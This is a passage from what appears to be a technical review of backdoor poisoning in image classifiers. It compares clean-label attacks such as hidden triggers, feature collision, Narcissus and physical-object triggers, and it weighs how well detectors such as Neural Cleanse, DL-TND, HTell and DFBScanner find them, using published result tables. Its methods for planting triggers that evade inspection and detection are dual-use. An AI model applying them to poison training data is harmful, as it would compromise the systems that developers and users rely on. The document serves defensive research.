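| Small custom network | 28.7% | 87.2% | 12.9% | 91.4% |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 83.7% | 5.5% | 97.0% |
| VGG-16 | 5.3% | 90.1% | 3.7% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 23.8% | 42.4% | 3.6% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-18 adapted to small images | 4.7% | 74.1% | 3.9% | 89.5% |
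| DenseNet-121 | 2.6% | 60.7% | 2.6% | 68.1% |

These figures are error rates, which differ slightly from an ASR because they count every wrong answer, not only the target class. The network also learns to rely on the pixel in images of the altered class and may fail to recognise that class without it, which most attackers would want to avoid. Alberti and colleagues wanted this effect as proof that the pixel was the cause. They had altered the validation images too, so accuracy looked normal during training, but a developer who tested the network on separate clean images would probably notice the failure.

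### Making the picture harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues took the opposite approach and made the deer harder for a network to recognise, so that the stamp became the easier cue. They altered each picture slightly before stamping it, but a person would still see a deer.

One method uses a generative network, which creates images, to move each picture a short distance towards another class, such as from a frog towards a horse. The other makes training harder with adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes calculated to make a separate, already trained classifier fail.

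With the adversarial version, altering 75 images (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the training set) gave an ASR above 50% for half of the classes. The method did not noticeably reduce clean accuracy, except when every image in the class was poisoned.

Turner and colleagues also tested this explanation. They altered 300 pictures of cars and tracked the network's error on them throughout training. The error was as low as on clean images, or lower, when the pictures had the stamp, but it stayed high without the stamp. The network was therefore relying on the stamp and had not learned to recognise these cars.

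A little random noise in the pictures made the attack stronger, but a lot made it weaker, so making pictures harder to classify is not enough by itself. This is probably because a backdoor has to work on clear pictures of other classes, where the trigger competes with strong evidence for the right answer. A network trained with the trigger only on blurred or noisy pictures may learn to use it only when clearer features are missing. Adversarial perturbations add features of a wrong class, so the network learns to follow the trigger despite them. This would also explain why they worked better than the generative method, whose pictures tended to be blurry.

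The stamp was the black-and-white BadNets pattern in a corner of the image. Developers often flip and crop training images at random to make a classifier more robust, and this made the corner stamp essentially useless. With copies in all four corners, the attack worked again, and random flips and crops even helped it. A test of a detector on "the clean-label attack" may therefore involve a fairly strong backdoor or almost none, depending on whether the training images were randomly flipped and cropped.

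### Hiding the trigger through feature collision

A classifier's earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and its final layer uses them to choose a class. Two images can look different to a person and still have nearly the same features. In a feature collision, the attacker exploits this by slightly changing a picture of one class until its features resemble those of a picture from another class.

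Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used feature collisions to cause a network to misclassify one chosen test image. To get a certain fish image classified as a dog, for example, the attacker alters a picture of a dog so that its features match those of the fish, then adds it to the training set with the correct label "dog". Training has to move the final layer's boundary between the classes to classify this picture correctly, which puts the fish on the dog side as well.

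When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a network, one poisoned image was enough to make it misclassify a chosen test image. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 test images they tried, while overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. They point out that these conditions favoured the attack, because the layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images and could fit all of those images.

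Training the whole network makes the attack much harder. The early layers can then change the features so that the poisoned dog moves back among the other dogs without the boundary shifting. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images, each mixed with a faint copy of the test image, to reach success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, used feature collision to plant a backdoor. They changed pictures of the target class until their features resembled those of other, patched pictures. The classifier learns to give the target label to anything with such features, including a patched image it has never seen. The patch appears in none of the training images, and the attacker reveals it only when using the backdoor. Saha and colleagues generated their patches from a 4 × 4 grid of random colours, so the triggers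 are RGB.

The tests used pairs of ImageNet classes and a patch that covered less than 2% of the image, and only the final layer was retrained. Because there were just two classes, every error on a patched image counted as a success for the attacker.

| Poisoned images | ASR, hidden trigger and correct labels | ASR, BadNets with false labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 56.3% | 57.6% |
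| 200 | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| 400 | 78.6% | 77.7% |

The hidden trigger worked about as well as BadNets here, but BadNets did unusually badly with a randomly placed patch and a mostly fixed network. The hidden trigger was less effective in harder settings. In a task with 20 classes, its attack success rate was 69.3% for images from one chosen source class but 30.7% for images from any class. In a two-class test, the rate fell from 49.6% to 35.4% when Saha and colleagues retrained three layers instead of one.

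*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that this attack is ineffective against networks trained from scratch, and presents a new one as the first hidden-trigger attack that works on them. The new attack matches gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, instead of features. The changed pictures have correct labels but push the weights in roughly the same direction as triggered pictures with false labels would.

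### Two meanings of "clean-label"

Shafahi and colleagues called their method a "clean-label" attack even though the fish in their experiment carried no trigger, and Turner and colleagues credit them with the idea of clean labels. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) uses the term in the same way and contrasts such attacks with backdoors, because the attacker doesn't modify the test images. In a 2020 paper on detecting backdoored models, Ren Wang and colleagues also call an attack clean-label when the model misclassifies one victim class without any stamp on the images.

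Here, "clean-label attack" refers only to backdoor attacks in which the poisoned images have correct labels and a trigger activates the backdoor when the model is in use. This includes hidden-trigger attacks, because the attacker still has to add the patch to an image to activate the backdoor.

If an attack has no trigger, detectors that check incoming images for one or search for a small patch have nothing to find. A poor score on such an attack is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would do against a correctly labelled image with a stamp.

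### How many images an attacker can poison

An attacker who alters existing images and leaves their labels correct can use only images of the target class. If all classes are the same size, this gives a simple relation:

poisoning rate = altered share of the target class ÷ number of classes

The limit of 10% in CIFAR-10 therefore falls to 1% with 100 classes and 0.1% with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. The practical limit is lower, because a network trained with the trigger on every image of a class may stop recognising the class without it. An attacker who can add new images, as Saha and colleagues did, can exceed these limits by making the class larger.

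Comparisons at equal poisoning rates can therefore be misleading. Poisoning 0.3% of the training set means poisoning 3% of the target class in CIFAR-10 but 60% in TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. A poisoning rate of 5%, common in tests of attacks with false labels, is impossible for a clean-label attack on TinyImageNet unless the attacker adds images.

### How well clean-label attacks work now

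*Narcissus* (2022) presents an attack that needs far fewer images. Its trigger is a pattern calculated to resemble the most typical features of the target class, so the network is likely to learn it. The attacker needs only some examples of that class. The paper reports success with 0.05% of the training data or less (at most 25 images in CIFAR-10) and an ASR 30 to 64 times that of earlier clean-label attacks. A ratio of 30 means the earlier attack's ASR was at most about 3%, so it had practically failed at such low poisoning rates.

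Tajalli and colleagues tested Narcissus alongside Grond, another clean-label attack, which is designed to leave few traces in the model's weights. The table shows the ASR on a ResNet18 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%.

| Data set | 0.3% as a share of the target class | Narcissus | Grond | BadNets (false labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 98.9% | 76.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 33.1% | 43.5% | 99.8% |
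| TinyImageNet | 60% | 99.0% | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Imagenette | about 3% | 13.6% | 1.8% | 86.7% |

Clean-label attacks can now match BadNets on some data sets, but they are much less dependable. Narcissus did far better with 3% of a class altered in CIFAR-10 than with 30% in CIFAR-100, so the altered share of the class doesn't explain why results vary between data sets. Imagenette's small size may be part of the reason for the results there, since it has only about 9,500 training images and 0.3% of them is fewer than 30.

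Poisoning more images strengthened the attack where it was weak. Narcissus reached 70.9% on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.7%, and 86.1% on Imagenette at 5%. But these rates meant tampering with a large share of the target class, 70% in CIFAR-100 and about half in Imagenette. At 0.3% on Imagenette, Narcissus hardly works, so missing it there is a less serious failure for a detector.

### Physical objects as triggers

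A real object is harder to use as a trigger with correct labels, because its size, angle and lighting change from one photograph to the next. Dao, Doan and Wong, in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2026), tested sunglasses and a fake beard on a face recogniser, and a tennis ball and a phone, both photographed with cats, on an animal classifier. In each test they altered 26 to 30 training images, which was 10% of the target class and less than 0.3% of the training set.

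None of the altered images showed the object. As in Sleeper Agent, small pixel changes gave them much the same effect on the network's training as mislabelled photographs of the object. The table gives the ASR for the most effective version of the attack when Dao and colleagues retrained the whole network.

| Object | Correct labels, new attack | Correct labels, stamped digital copy (Turner and colleagues' method) | False labels, photographs of the object | False labels, stamped digital copy |
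|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 99.1% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 17.3% |
| Fake beard | 100.0% | 1.0% | 100.0% | 59.5% |
| Tennis ball | 75.3% | 0.9% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Phone | 61.5% | 0.0% | 56.4% | 1.2% |

Dao and colleagues conclude that their attack can outperform one that uses false labels. Its lead over three runs is 2.3 percentage points for the tennis ball and 5.1 for the phone, but the standard deviations are as high as 4.9 points, so it is safer to say that the two attacks work about equally well. They also used half of the photographs of each object to design the attack and then measured the ASR on all of them, which may have raised the figures. They tested each object with only one pair of source and target classes.

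The older method's failure doesn't contradict Turner and colleagues' results, since they used a fixed pattern and usually more images. In a separate comparison using the tennis ball, Sleeper Agent reached 62.9% and the hidden-trigger attack by Saha and colleagues reached 1.1%. This is consistent with what Souri and colleagues report, that the hidden-trigger attack depends on a mostly fixed network.

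The new attack has a similar weakness, because it depends on knowing the victim's architecture. Images designed with a ResNet18 gave an ASR of 81.5% on another ResNet18 but at most 0.4% on three other architectures. Designing them with all four architectures raised the ASR to between 87.4% and 93.7% on three of them and to 37.2% on the fourth, a small vision transformer. The attacker still has to include the victim's architecture in the set.

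### Can people spot the poisoned images?

Clean-label attacks can survive human inspection, as researchers often say, when the inspector only compares each picture with its label. An inspector who looks for tampering may still notice a stamp, stripes or unusual noise.

Turner and colleagues wanted the labels to look right but did not try to make the changes to the images invisible. Stronger perturbations made their attack more effective but the labels less believable, so they limited the perturbation's size. The largest change they allowed, if spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, would shift each colour value by about five levels. They report that all the images they inspected matched their labels, but they were judging their own attack. The full-strength stamp remained plainly visible, and they describe it as unnatural. A fainter stamp needed about 300 poisoned images instead of 75.

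Other researchers report similar limits. Barni and colleagues describe their stripes on traffic signs as almost invisible, but not perfectly so. Alberti and colleagues acknowledge that an attentive viewer can find their single pixel. Dao and colleagues found that the usual way of limiting pixel changes left visible noise on faces, so they added a smoothing step to reduce it.

Saha and colleagues make the strongest claim, that manual inspection is almost certain to miss their poisoned images. The claim is plausible because they changed each colour value by at most 16 levels and the patch does not appear in the images, but they did not test it with human viewers. Software might still find such images, because it can also examine their features.

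## Can the trigger be reconstructed from the model?

A developer who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training images but can still search the model for a trigger. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign many different images to that class. The target class of a backdoored model should need an unusually small patch, because the attacker has already trained the model to assign images containing the trigger to that class.

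### How Neural Cleanse searches

The defender needs the model's weights and some clean images. The defender picks a class t and stamps a trigger on the images using the attacker's formula, in which the mask m sets the trigger's location and the pattern d sets its colours.

The attacker chose m and d, then trained the weights. The defender does the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting m and d in small steps to reduce this sum:

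(average error on the stamped images, counting t as the right answer) + λ · |m|

The error is low when the model assigns the stamped images to class t. The norm |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so it grows with the size of the trigger. λ sets the balance between the error and the norm. If λ is too low, the search may return a pattern that covers much of the image, and if it is too high, the mask shrinks until the pattern no longer changes the model's prediction. Mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 so that the search can adjust them gradually.

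The defender repeats the search for every class, which means ten searches on CIFAR-10 and 200 on TinyImageNet. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* that Neural Cleanse needed more than 24 hours for one vision transformer trained on TinyImageNet.

### Deciding whether a norm is unusually small

The searches produce one norm per class. One class will have the smallest norm even if the model has no backdoor, so Neural Cleanse tests whether that norm is an outlier. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a single extreme value hardly affects.

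Chen and colleagues print the ten norms that a search of this kind found for a clean CIFAR-10 model. The median is 197.

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 254 | 107 | 123 | 126 | 233 | 169 | 187 | 260 | 265 | 207 |
| Distance from the median | 57 | 90 | 74 | 71 | 36 | 28 | 10 | 63 | 68 | 10 |

The MAD, the median of the distances in the last row, is 60. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 89 and makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. A class's score is its distance from the median divided by 89, so class 1, which has the smallest norm, scores 90 / 89 = 1.01. The usual threshold is 2, which *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes as giving 95% confidence. Class 1 scores below that, so the test correctly finds nothing wrong with this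 model.

A rule that simply selects the class with the smallest norm would have selected class 1, which is also the target class in Chen and colleagues' attacks. So when a search selects class 1 in one of their backdoored models, the backdoor may not be the only reason.

The norm of class 1 would have to fall below 197 − 2 × 89, or about 19, for the test to flag it. The median and the MAD would stay the same, because class 1 already has the smallest norm and the largest distance from the median. If the norm counts pixel positions, as a passage in Chen and colleagues' appendix suggests, an exact reconstruction of a 4 × 4 patch would have a norm of 16 and a score of 2.03. A 5 × 5 patch would have a norm of 25 and a score of 1.93, so the test would miss it. The search could still find a small enough trigger if part of the 5 × 5 patch activated the backdoor.

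The cut-off depends on how much the other classes vary. If the MAD in this example were 67 instead of 60, the cut-off would be below zero, and the test could not flag any class, however small its trigger.

Clean models can also fail the test by chance. If the norms were independent and normally distributed, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of being flagged for a low norm, so about one in five clean models with ten classes would have at least one flagged class.

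### What the search assumes about the trigger

The search looks for one fixed pattern in one fixed place that works on images of any class, and the outlier test requires the pattern to be small. A patch like the one in BadNets meets all these conditions, but many other triggers do not.

The pattern d has three values per pixel, so the search covers every RGB patch, including gray-scale ones. The defender doesn't need to know which kind the attacker used.

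Colour can still affect the norm through the mask. If the mask has one value per pixel position, replacing a pixel adds the same amount to the norm whatever its new colour. Wang and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, use a separate mask value for each channel. Replacing all three channels then adds three times as much to the norm as replacing one, so the search may return a pattern that changes only the blue values, for example, even if the attacker's patch was gray.

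A trigger's position can affect whether the search finds it, even when the colours stay the same. When Chen and colleagues put an RGB patch in the upper right corner of CIFAR-10 images, the search identified the correct class. With the patch in the bottom left corner, it identified class 5 instead, where its pattern had a norm of 121.9. Its pattern for the true target had a norm of 251.6 and an ASR of only 13.7%, so the search had not found the backdoor at all. These results come from individual models, so they don't show that one corner is generally harder.

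**Large patches.** The search can find a large trigger, but the smallest-norm rule can still select the wrong class. Chen and colleagues tested a 64 × 64 RGB patch on Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class version of ImageNet. For the true target, the search found a pattern with a norm of 1,179 and an ASR of 97.7%. The rule selected another class because its pattern had a norm of 13.9, but that pattern's ASR on test images was 9.8%, about chance level.

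This may be because Chen and colleagues ran the search on random noise instead of photographs, and a pattern that changes the model's prediction on noise may not change it on a photograph. A defender with some clean images can check for this by stamping the pattern on images that the search did not use and measuring how often the prediction changes.

A faint overlay has a low mask value at every position, and these values add up. On a CIFAR-10 image, an overlay with m = 0.2 has a norm of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205. This is more than the median for the clean model above, so even a perfect reconstruction would look ordinary. An overlay half as strong would have a norm of about 102, which is still far above the cut-off of 19.

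**Warps.** The stamping formula can't describe a warp, because the new value of each pixel depends on the surrounding image. The search may still find a patch with a similar effect on the model. Chen and colleagues tried this on a model with a WaNet backdoor, and the search identified the correct class with a norm of 31.3. If the other classes had the same norms as in the clean model, the score would be 1.86, just short of the threshold. The pattern had an ASR of 40.1%. Chen and colleagues had switched off the random noise in the original WaNet attack, and they report that reconstruction failed when it was on.

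Sample-specific attacks such as Input-Aware and ISSBA change each image differently, so the search has no single pattern d to find. It can succeed only if the model also responds to a fixed pattern.

**Source-specific triggers.** Suppose a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model works only on frogs. The search uses images from all nine non-target classes, but the attacker's trigger would change the model's answer on only one ninth of them. The average error would stay high, so the search would look for a different and probably larger pattern. The defender could instead search each pair of source and target classes, but this would take 90 searches on CIFAR-10 and 39,800 on TinyImageNet.

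Neural Cleanse tests only whether a pattern changes the trained model's predictions. It never uses the training labels, so the correct labels in a clean-label attack need not make the backdoor harder to find. The stamp used by Turner et al. and the hidden patch used by Saha et al. both fit the stamping formula.

The training method can still matter indirectly. Clean-label attacks often produce weaker backdoors, and if a patch works on only half of the images, the search for it ends with a high error. Some clean-label triggers, such as the stripes used by Barni and colleagues, also cover the whole image, so a detector might miss them for the same reason it misses an overlay trained with false labels.

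### Backdoored models respond to alternative triggers

The reconstructed trigger is often not the one the attacker used. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed triggers with their own method, some differed from the originals in colour or position. They suggest this happens because convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image, so more patterns activate the backdoor. The patch that Chen and colleagues found for WaNet is a clearer example. The attacker had trained the model to respond to a warp, but it also responded to the stamped patch on 40.1% of the images.

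These alternative triggers can help a detector, because a search for patches may find a backdoor whose real trigger is not a patch. But the reconstruction may differ from the original in colour and size, so a coloured one doesn't prove that the attacker used an RGB patch. If the defender retrains the model to ignore the reconstructed pattern, the attacker's trigger may still work.

### Comparing two searches instead of measuring size

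Wang and colleagues (not the Neural Cleanse team) designed DL-TND, a detector that doesn't rely on the size of the trigger. It needs at least one clean image per class and runs two searches for each class.

One search looks for a single pattern that changes the model's answers on images from all the other classes but not on images from class k. The other takes each image from the other classes separately and looks for a change that makes the model assign it to class k. If k is the target of a backdoor, both searches should find the same shortcut, whereas a clean model has no common shortcut for them to find.

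DL-TND checks this by comparing the two sets of features in the last layer before the model computes its class scores. It measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In the examples that Wang and colleagues plot, the similarities are close to 1 for the target class and spread around 0 for other classes and for clean models. The detector flags a class if a summary of its similarities, such as the median, exceeds a threshold.

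Wang and colleagues trained 85 backdoored and 85 clean models with three architectures. They used small dots, crosses and triangles as triggers on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and watermarks, which cover more of the image, on Restricted ImageNet. The poisoning rate was 10% to 12%. The table gives the results with a threshold of 0.7 for DL-TND.

| Data set and trigger | Backdoored models flagged, DL-TND | Backdoored models flagged, Neural Cleanse | Clean models flagged, DL-TND | Clean models flagged, Neural Cleanse |
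|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small shapes | 39 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GTSRB, small shapes | 29 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Restricted ImageNet, watermarks | 14 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| All | 82 of 85 | 48 of 85 | 1 of 85 | 31 of 85 |

On the watermarks, Neural Cleanse flagged as many clean models as backdoored ones, so its results could not be used to tell them apart. This fits the argument that a test based on trigger size fails on large triggers. However, all the watermark models were trained on ImageNet and all the small-shape models on other data sets, so the choice of images may also have contributed to the failure. Neural Cleanse also did poorly on the small shapes, although a test based on size should work well on them.

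Part of DL-TND's lead comes from its fixed threshold. When Wang and colleagues applied the MAD test to its similarities instead, it flagged 74 of the 85 backdoored models and 18 of the 85 clean ones. Both results are still better than Neural Cleanse's, but the false-alarm rate is 21%, compared with 1% for the fixed threshold. However, a fixed threshold is harder to choose for someone who has only one model to examine.

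Attack strength also mattered. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the average ASR was 99% and DL-TND had an AUROC of 0.99. At 0.5%, the ASR was 30% and the AUROC fell to 0.82.

### Searching without clean images

Wang and colleagues also designed DF-TND for defenders who have no clean images. It starts from any image, even random noise, and looks for a small change that makes the neurons in the last feature layer as active as possible. The search also adjusts how much weight each neuron gets, so the defender doesn't have to guess which ones belong to the backdoor. DF-TND then checks how much each class's score has risen. In one backdoored model, the target class's score rose by at least 600 on each of ten images, while no score in a clean model rose by more than 10.

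DF-TND had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on a set of ten backdoored and ten clean models. The pattern it found often resembled the real trigger, and its area grew when Wang and colleagues enlarged the trigger from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 pixels.

They also report an AUROC of 0.92 on 40 models, half of which had undergone a clean-label attack. The attack follows Shafahi and colleagues and has no trigger, so the result is weak evidence about clean-label attacks that use a patch. Wang and colleagues don't report a clean-label result for DL-TND.

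Other reconstruction methods look for something more general than a patch. FeatureRE searches for a change in the network's features rather than in the input pixels. A warp alters the pixels of every image differently, but it may still move their features in roughly the same direction, which would give the search one change to find. The later methods UNICORN and BTI-DBF also search wider spaces than Neural Cleanse does.

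### Detectors that skip reconstruction

A defender may only need to know whether a model has a backdoor, and several recent detectors answer this without reconstructing a trigger.

For each class, MM-BD starts from random noise and searches for an input that maximises the gap between that class's score and the next-highest score. An unusually large gap suggests a backdoor. MM-BD is meant to work on any type of trigger because it has no mask or size penalty.

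HTell, the detector by Yu and colleagues, examines only the model's head, the final part that turns features into class scores. It feeds the head random numbers in place of features and averages the resulting probabilities for each class. The idea is that a backdoor enlarges the range of features that the head assigns to the target class, so the head assigns more of the random inputs to that class too. HTell flags the model if one class's average probability is unusually high.

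*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which examines the weights of the final layer without running the model. DFBScanner calculates up to 62 statistics for each class, such as the average weight, and combines them into one score per class. It then compares the scores with the average for clean models.

The HTell and DFBScanner papers share a first author and use similar collections of models. The table shows the HTell paper's results for 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models, with the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate in each cell. The MNIST models contain only BadNets backdoors, while those on the other data sets contain a mixture of patches, overlays, warps and sample-specific triggers.

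| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 100% / 0% | 52.8% / 18.2% | 54.2% / 12.8% | 61.1% / 15.9% |
| FeatureRE | 75.0% / 0% | 27.6% / 11.7% | 38.9% / 12.1% | 69.3% / 15.9% |
| DF-TND | 40.0% / 50.0% | 20.0% / 4.5% | 7.1% / 9.0% | 0.7% / 2.3% |
| MM-BD | 60.0% / 22.7% | 31.9% / 26.0% | 40.4% / 15.4% | 20.0% / 15.9% |
| BARBIE (2025) | 95.0% / 15.0% | 86.2% / 62.3% | 86.7% / 61.5% | 92.1% / 68.2% |
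| HTell | 100% / 0% | 98.1% / 3.9% | 99.1% / 1.1% | 99.3% / 0% |

Neural Cleanse found every BadNets backdoor on MNIST but little more than half of the backdoors on the other data sets. Yu and colleagues write that it did well on BadNets and failed on more complex triggers, though they don't give its results for each attack. FeatureRE searches a wider space but did better than Neural Cleanse only on TinyImageNet. BARBIE, which examines the later layers of the network, found most of the backdoors but also flagged about three fifths of the clean models.

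The designers of the winning detector reported these figures, and some should be treated with caution. To save time on GTSRB and TinyImageNet, Yu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse only on the suspected target class instead of searching every class. Their paper also gives Neural Cleanse an overall detection rate of 47.2%, but the rates for individual data sets imply about 56%. DF-TND has an overall rate of 7.3% in the HTell paper but 22.4% in the DFBScanner paper. The two papers' model collections are not identical, but such a large difference suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of models and thresholds.

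### How the new detectors fare on different patches

Yu and colleagues also varied the BadNets patch, planting eight versions with different sizes, positions and colours in each of five architectures. The table again gives the detection and false-alarm rates.

| Architecture | MM-BD, CIFAR-10 | HTell, CIFAR-10 | MM-BD, GTSRB | HTell, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 87.5% / 15% | 96.9% / 0% | 42.5% / 20% | 97.5% / 0% |
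| VGG16 | 18.8% / 40% | 100% / 5% | 85.0% / 15% | 100% / 5% |
| GoogLeNet | 6.3% / 50% | 100% / 0% | 17.5% / 10% | 100% / 0% |
| ResNet18 | 25.0% / 10% | 96.9% / 0% | 77.5% / 5% | 100% / 0% |
| PreactResNet18 | 46.9% / 20% | 96.9% / 5% | 95.0% / 35% | 95.0% / 0% |

MM-BD's detection rate for the same eight patches ranged from 6.3% to 95%, depending on the architecture and the data set. Detection also varied by patch. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD found one patch in every model except the GoogLeNet ones, but another in only four of 20. Yu and colleagues don't separate gray patches from coloured ones, so their results can't show whether colour was the reason.

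DFBScanner's detection rate also depends on the model's architecture. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, it found all 32 patch backdoors in ResNet18 models but only eight of 32 in a small convolutional network. Yu and colleagues suggest that the small network spreads the traces of the backdoor over several final layers, while DFBScanner examines only the last.

A lower poisoning rate made HTell slightly less reliable. In three sizes of ResNet with the eight patches, it found all 48 backdoors at a poisoning rate of 10%, 46 at 5% and 43 at 1%.

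### Clean-label attacks and backdoors without a single target

HTell usually detects a backdoor by finding one class that stands out. Yu and colleagues argue that a clean-label attack may not produce such a class, so they used a variant that compares the model's whole set of class averages with those of clean models. This variant can flag a model as backdoored but can't identify the target class. They tested it on ResNet18 models with four clean-label attacks.

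| Clean-label attack | Trigger or method | Backdoored models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | Sine-wave stripes | 21 of 22 |
| LC | Calculated changes to the poisoned images | 21 of 22 |
| Narcissus | Pattern that resembles the target class | 22 of 22 |
| DataFree | Fine-tuning on a substitute data set | 22 of 22 |

The variant also flagged three of 30 clean models. It did about as well as HTell did on attacks with false labels, but its false-alarm rate was higher, and the test covered only one architecture. Yu and colleagues don't report how the usual rule would have done on these models, so the results don't show how much difference the labels made.

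The same variant flagged 693 of 700 models backdoored with all-to-all attacks. A search for one pattern that sends every image to the same class is poorly suited to these attacks, because the class the trigger produces depends on the image's original class.

HTell can also find backdoors created without poisoned images. It flagged all 64 models in which the researchers planted a DFBA backdoor by changing the weights, while MM-BD flagged only two.

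### What the new detectors still need

Yu and colleagues call HTell "data-free" because it needs no images, but they set its thresholds using 85 clean and 485 backdoored models. They used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models for DFBScanner. A defender with a new architecture would have to train or find such a collection.

The backdoored models used to set the thresholds may also resemble the ones in the test. To check whether this matters, the DFBScanner paper repeated the calibration with a random half of the attacks. The detection rate was still 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and at least 96.8% on the other data sets, so DFBScanner doesn't need to be calibrated on every attack. The paper also tested it without any calibration models, by looking for outliers in a collection of mostly clean models. This found nearly all the backdoored models, but it doesn't help someone who has only one model.

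HTell and DFBScanner can both miss a backdoor that lies outside the final layers. When the attack left those layers the same as in a clean model, HTell's detection rate fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB, and DFBScanner's fell to 11.7% and 2.5%. Feeding the random numbers into an earlier layer raised HTell's rates to 92.1% and 89.3%. Neural Cleanse tests the whole network from input to output, so it doesn't depend on which layers contain the backdoor, but neither paper reports its results on these models.

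## What does a direct comparison of gray-scale, RGB and clean-label triggers show?

Most tests of model detectors pool many kinds of backdoor, so they can't show how a detector does on each kind of trigger. In *Quarantine*, Chen and colleagues report separate results for gray-scale, RGB and clean-label triggers on the same network and data set. They were testing a new way of reconstructing triggers, not comparing trigger types, and the three attacks differ in other ways too.

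The method relies on pruning, which removes weights from a network by setting them to zero. Chen and colleagues found that a backdoor survives much heavier pruning than the ability to classify ordinary images. A heavily pruned network may therefore contain the backdoor and little else, which should make the trigger easier to reconstruct.

### Pruning until little but the backdoor remains

The defender removes the 20% of the trained network's weights that are closest to zero, resets the remaining weights to their values after the third pass through the training data, and trains the smaller network. They then repeat the procedure. After n rounds, a fraction 0.8^n of the weights remains, which is 41% after four rounds and 0.05% after 34.

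Clean accuracy and the ASR both stayed close to those of the unpruned ("dense") network until about 90% of the weights were removed. They diverged once more than 99% were removed. One network with an RGB trigger and only 0.05% of its weights left had a clean accuracy of 11.4%, barely above chance, but its ASR was still 94.5%.

These two figures alone don't prove that the pruned network responds to the trigger, because a network that assigned every image to the target class would have a clean accuracy of 10% and an ASR of 100%. Such a network would need almost no trigger, but Chen and colleagues found a pattern with a norm of 40.4 when they searched the pruned network using clean photographs. A more direct check would be to measure the share of unstamped images that the network assigns to the target class.

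The method needs no clean images, but it needs the training data because each round includes retraining. It also needs a copy of the weights from early in training, or enough computing power to retrain the network from the start. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use it in this form. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that pruning makes detection slow.

Chen and colleagues also tried other ways of pruning. Removing 10% of the weights per round worked too, but removing 40% did not. Pruning in a single round also produced a network that kept the backdoor if the weights were chosen by size, but removing weights at random did not.

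### Choosing the right pruned network

The defender now has a series of networks, from lightly to extremely pruned, and has to pick the one that best preserves the backdoor. They can't measure the attack success rate because they don't know the trigger, so Chen and colleagues calculate a "Trojan score" for each network from its errors on the training data.

They make a copy of the pruned network and train it for ten more steps on the same poisoned data. They then mix the weights of the two networks in different proportions and look for the mixture with the highest error:

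S = max E(α · A + (1 − α) · B) − (E(A) + E(B)) / 2

Here A is the pruned network, B is the copy and E is the error on the training set. The maximum is over all mixing proportions α from 0 to 1. Suppose A misclassifies 60% of the training images, B misclassifies 50% and the worst mixture misclassifies 75%. The score, called an error barrier, is then 75 − 55 = 20 percentage points.

If a little extra training barely changes how the network works, the mixtures do about as well as the two originals and the score is close to zero. Chen and colleagues expect this for a model without a backdoor. In a backdoored model, the extremely pruned network keeps the backdoor but loses most of its ability to recognise the classes. A few more training steps reduce its ASR and move it towards a different solution, with a barrier between the two. In their examples, the score peaked at the network that kept a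 high ASR under extreme pruning. For the gray-scale trigger, that network had lost more than 99.97% of its weights.

The search's success depends heavily on which network is searched. For each of the three triggers, Chen and colleagues also searched one network that had kept both its accuracy and its backdoor, and another that had lost both. Only one of these six searches identified the right class, and the pattern it found had an ASR of 28.3%.

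### Results for the three triggers

The main comparison uses CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20s, a small network. The patch is 5 × 5 pixels, in the upper right corner. Chen and colleagues reconstructed it using a version of Neural Cleanse with an added penalty that favours smooth patterns. They stamped the candidate patterns on 100 images of random noise, first with the dense network and then with the pruned network that had the peak score.

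| Trigger | Dense network: norm | Dense network: ASR | Pruned network: norm | Pruned network: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray-scale | 196.8 | 71.4% | 68.0 | 91.2% |
| RGB | 78.7 | 48.0% | 29.8 | 99.6% |
| Clean-label | 48.6 | 9.6% | 14.0 | 99.8% |

The ASR here is for the reconstructed pattern, not the attacker's own trigger. All six searches found the right target class, and pruning gave a smaller and more effective pattern for every trigger.

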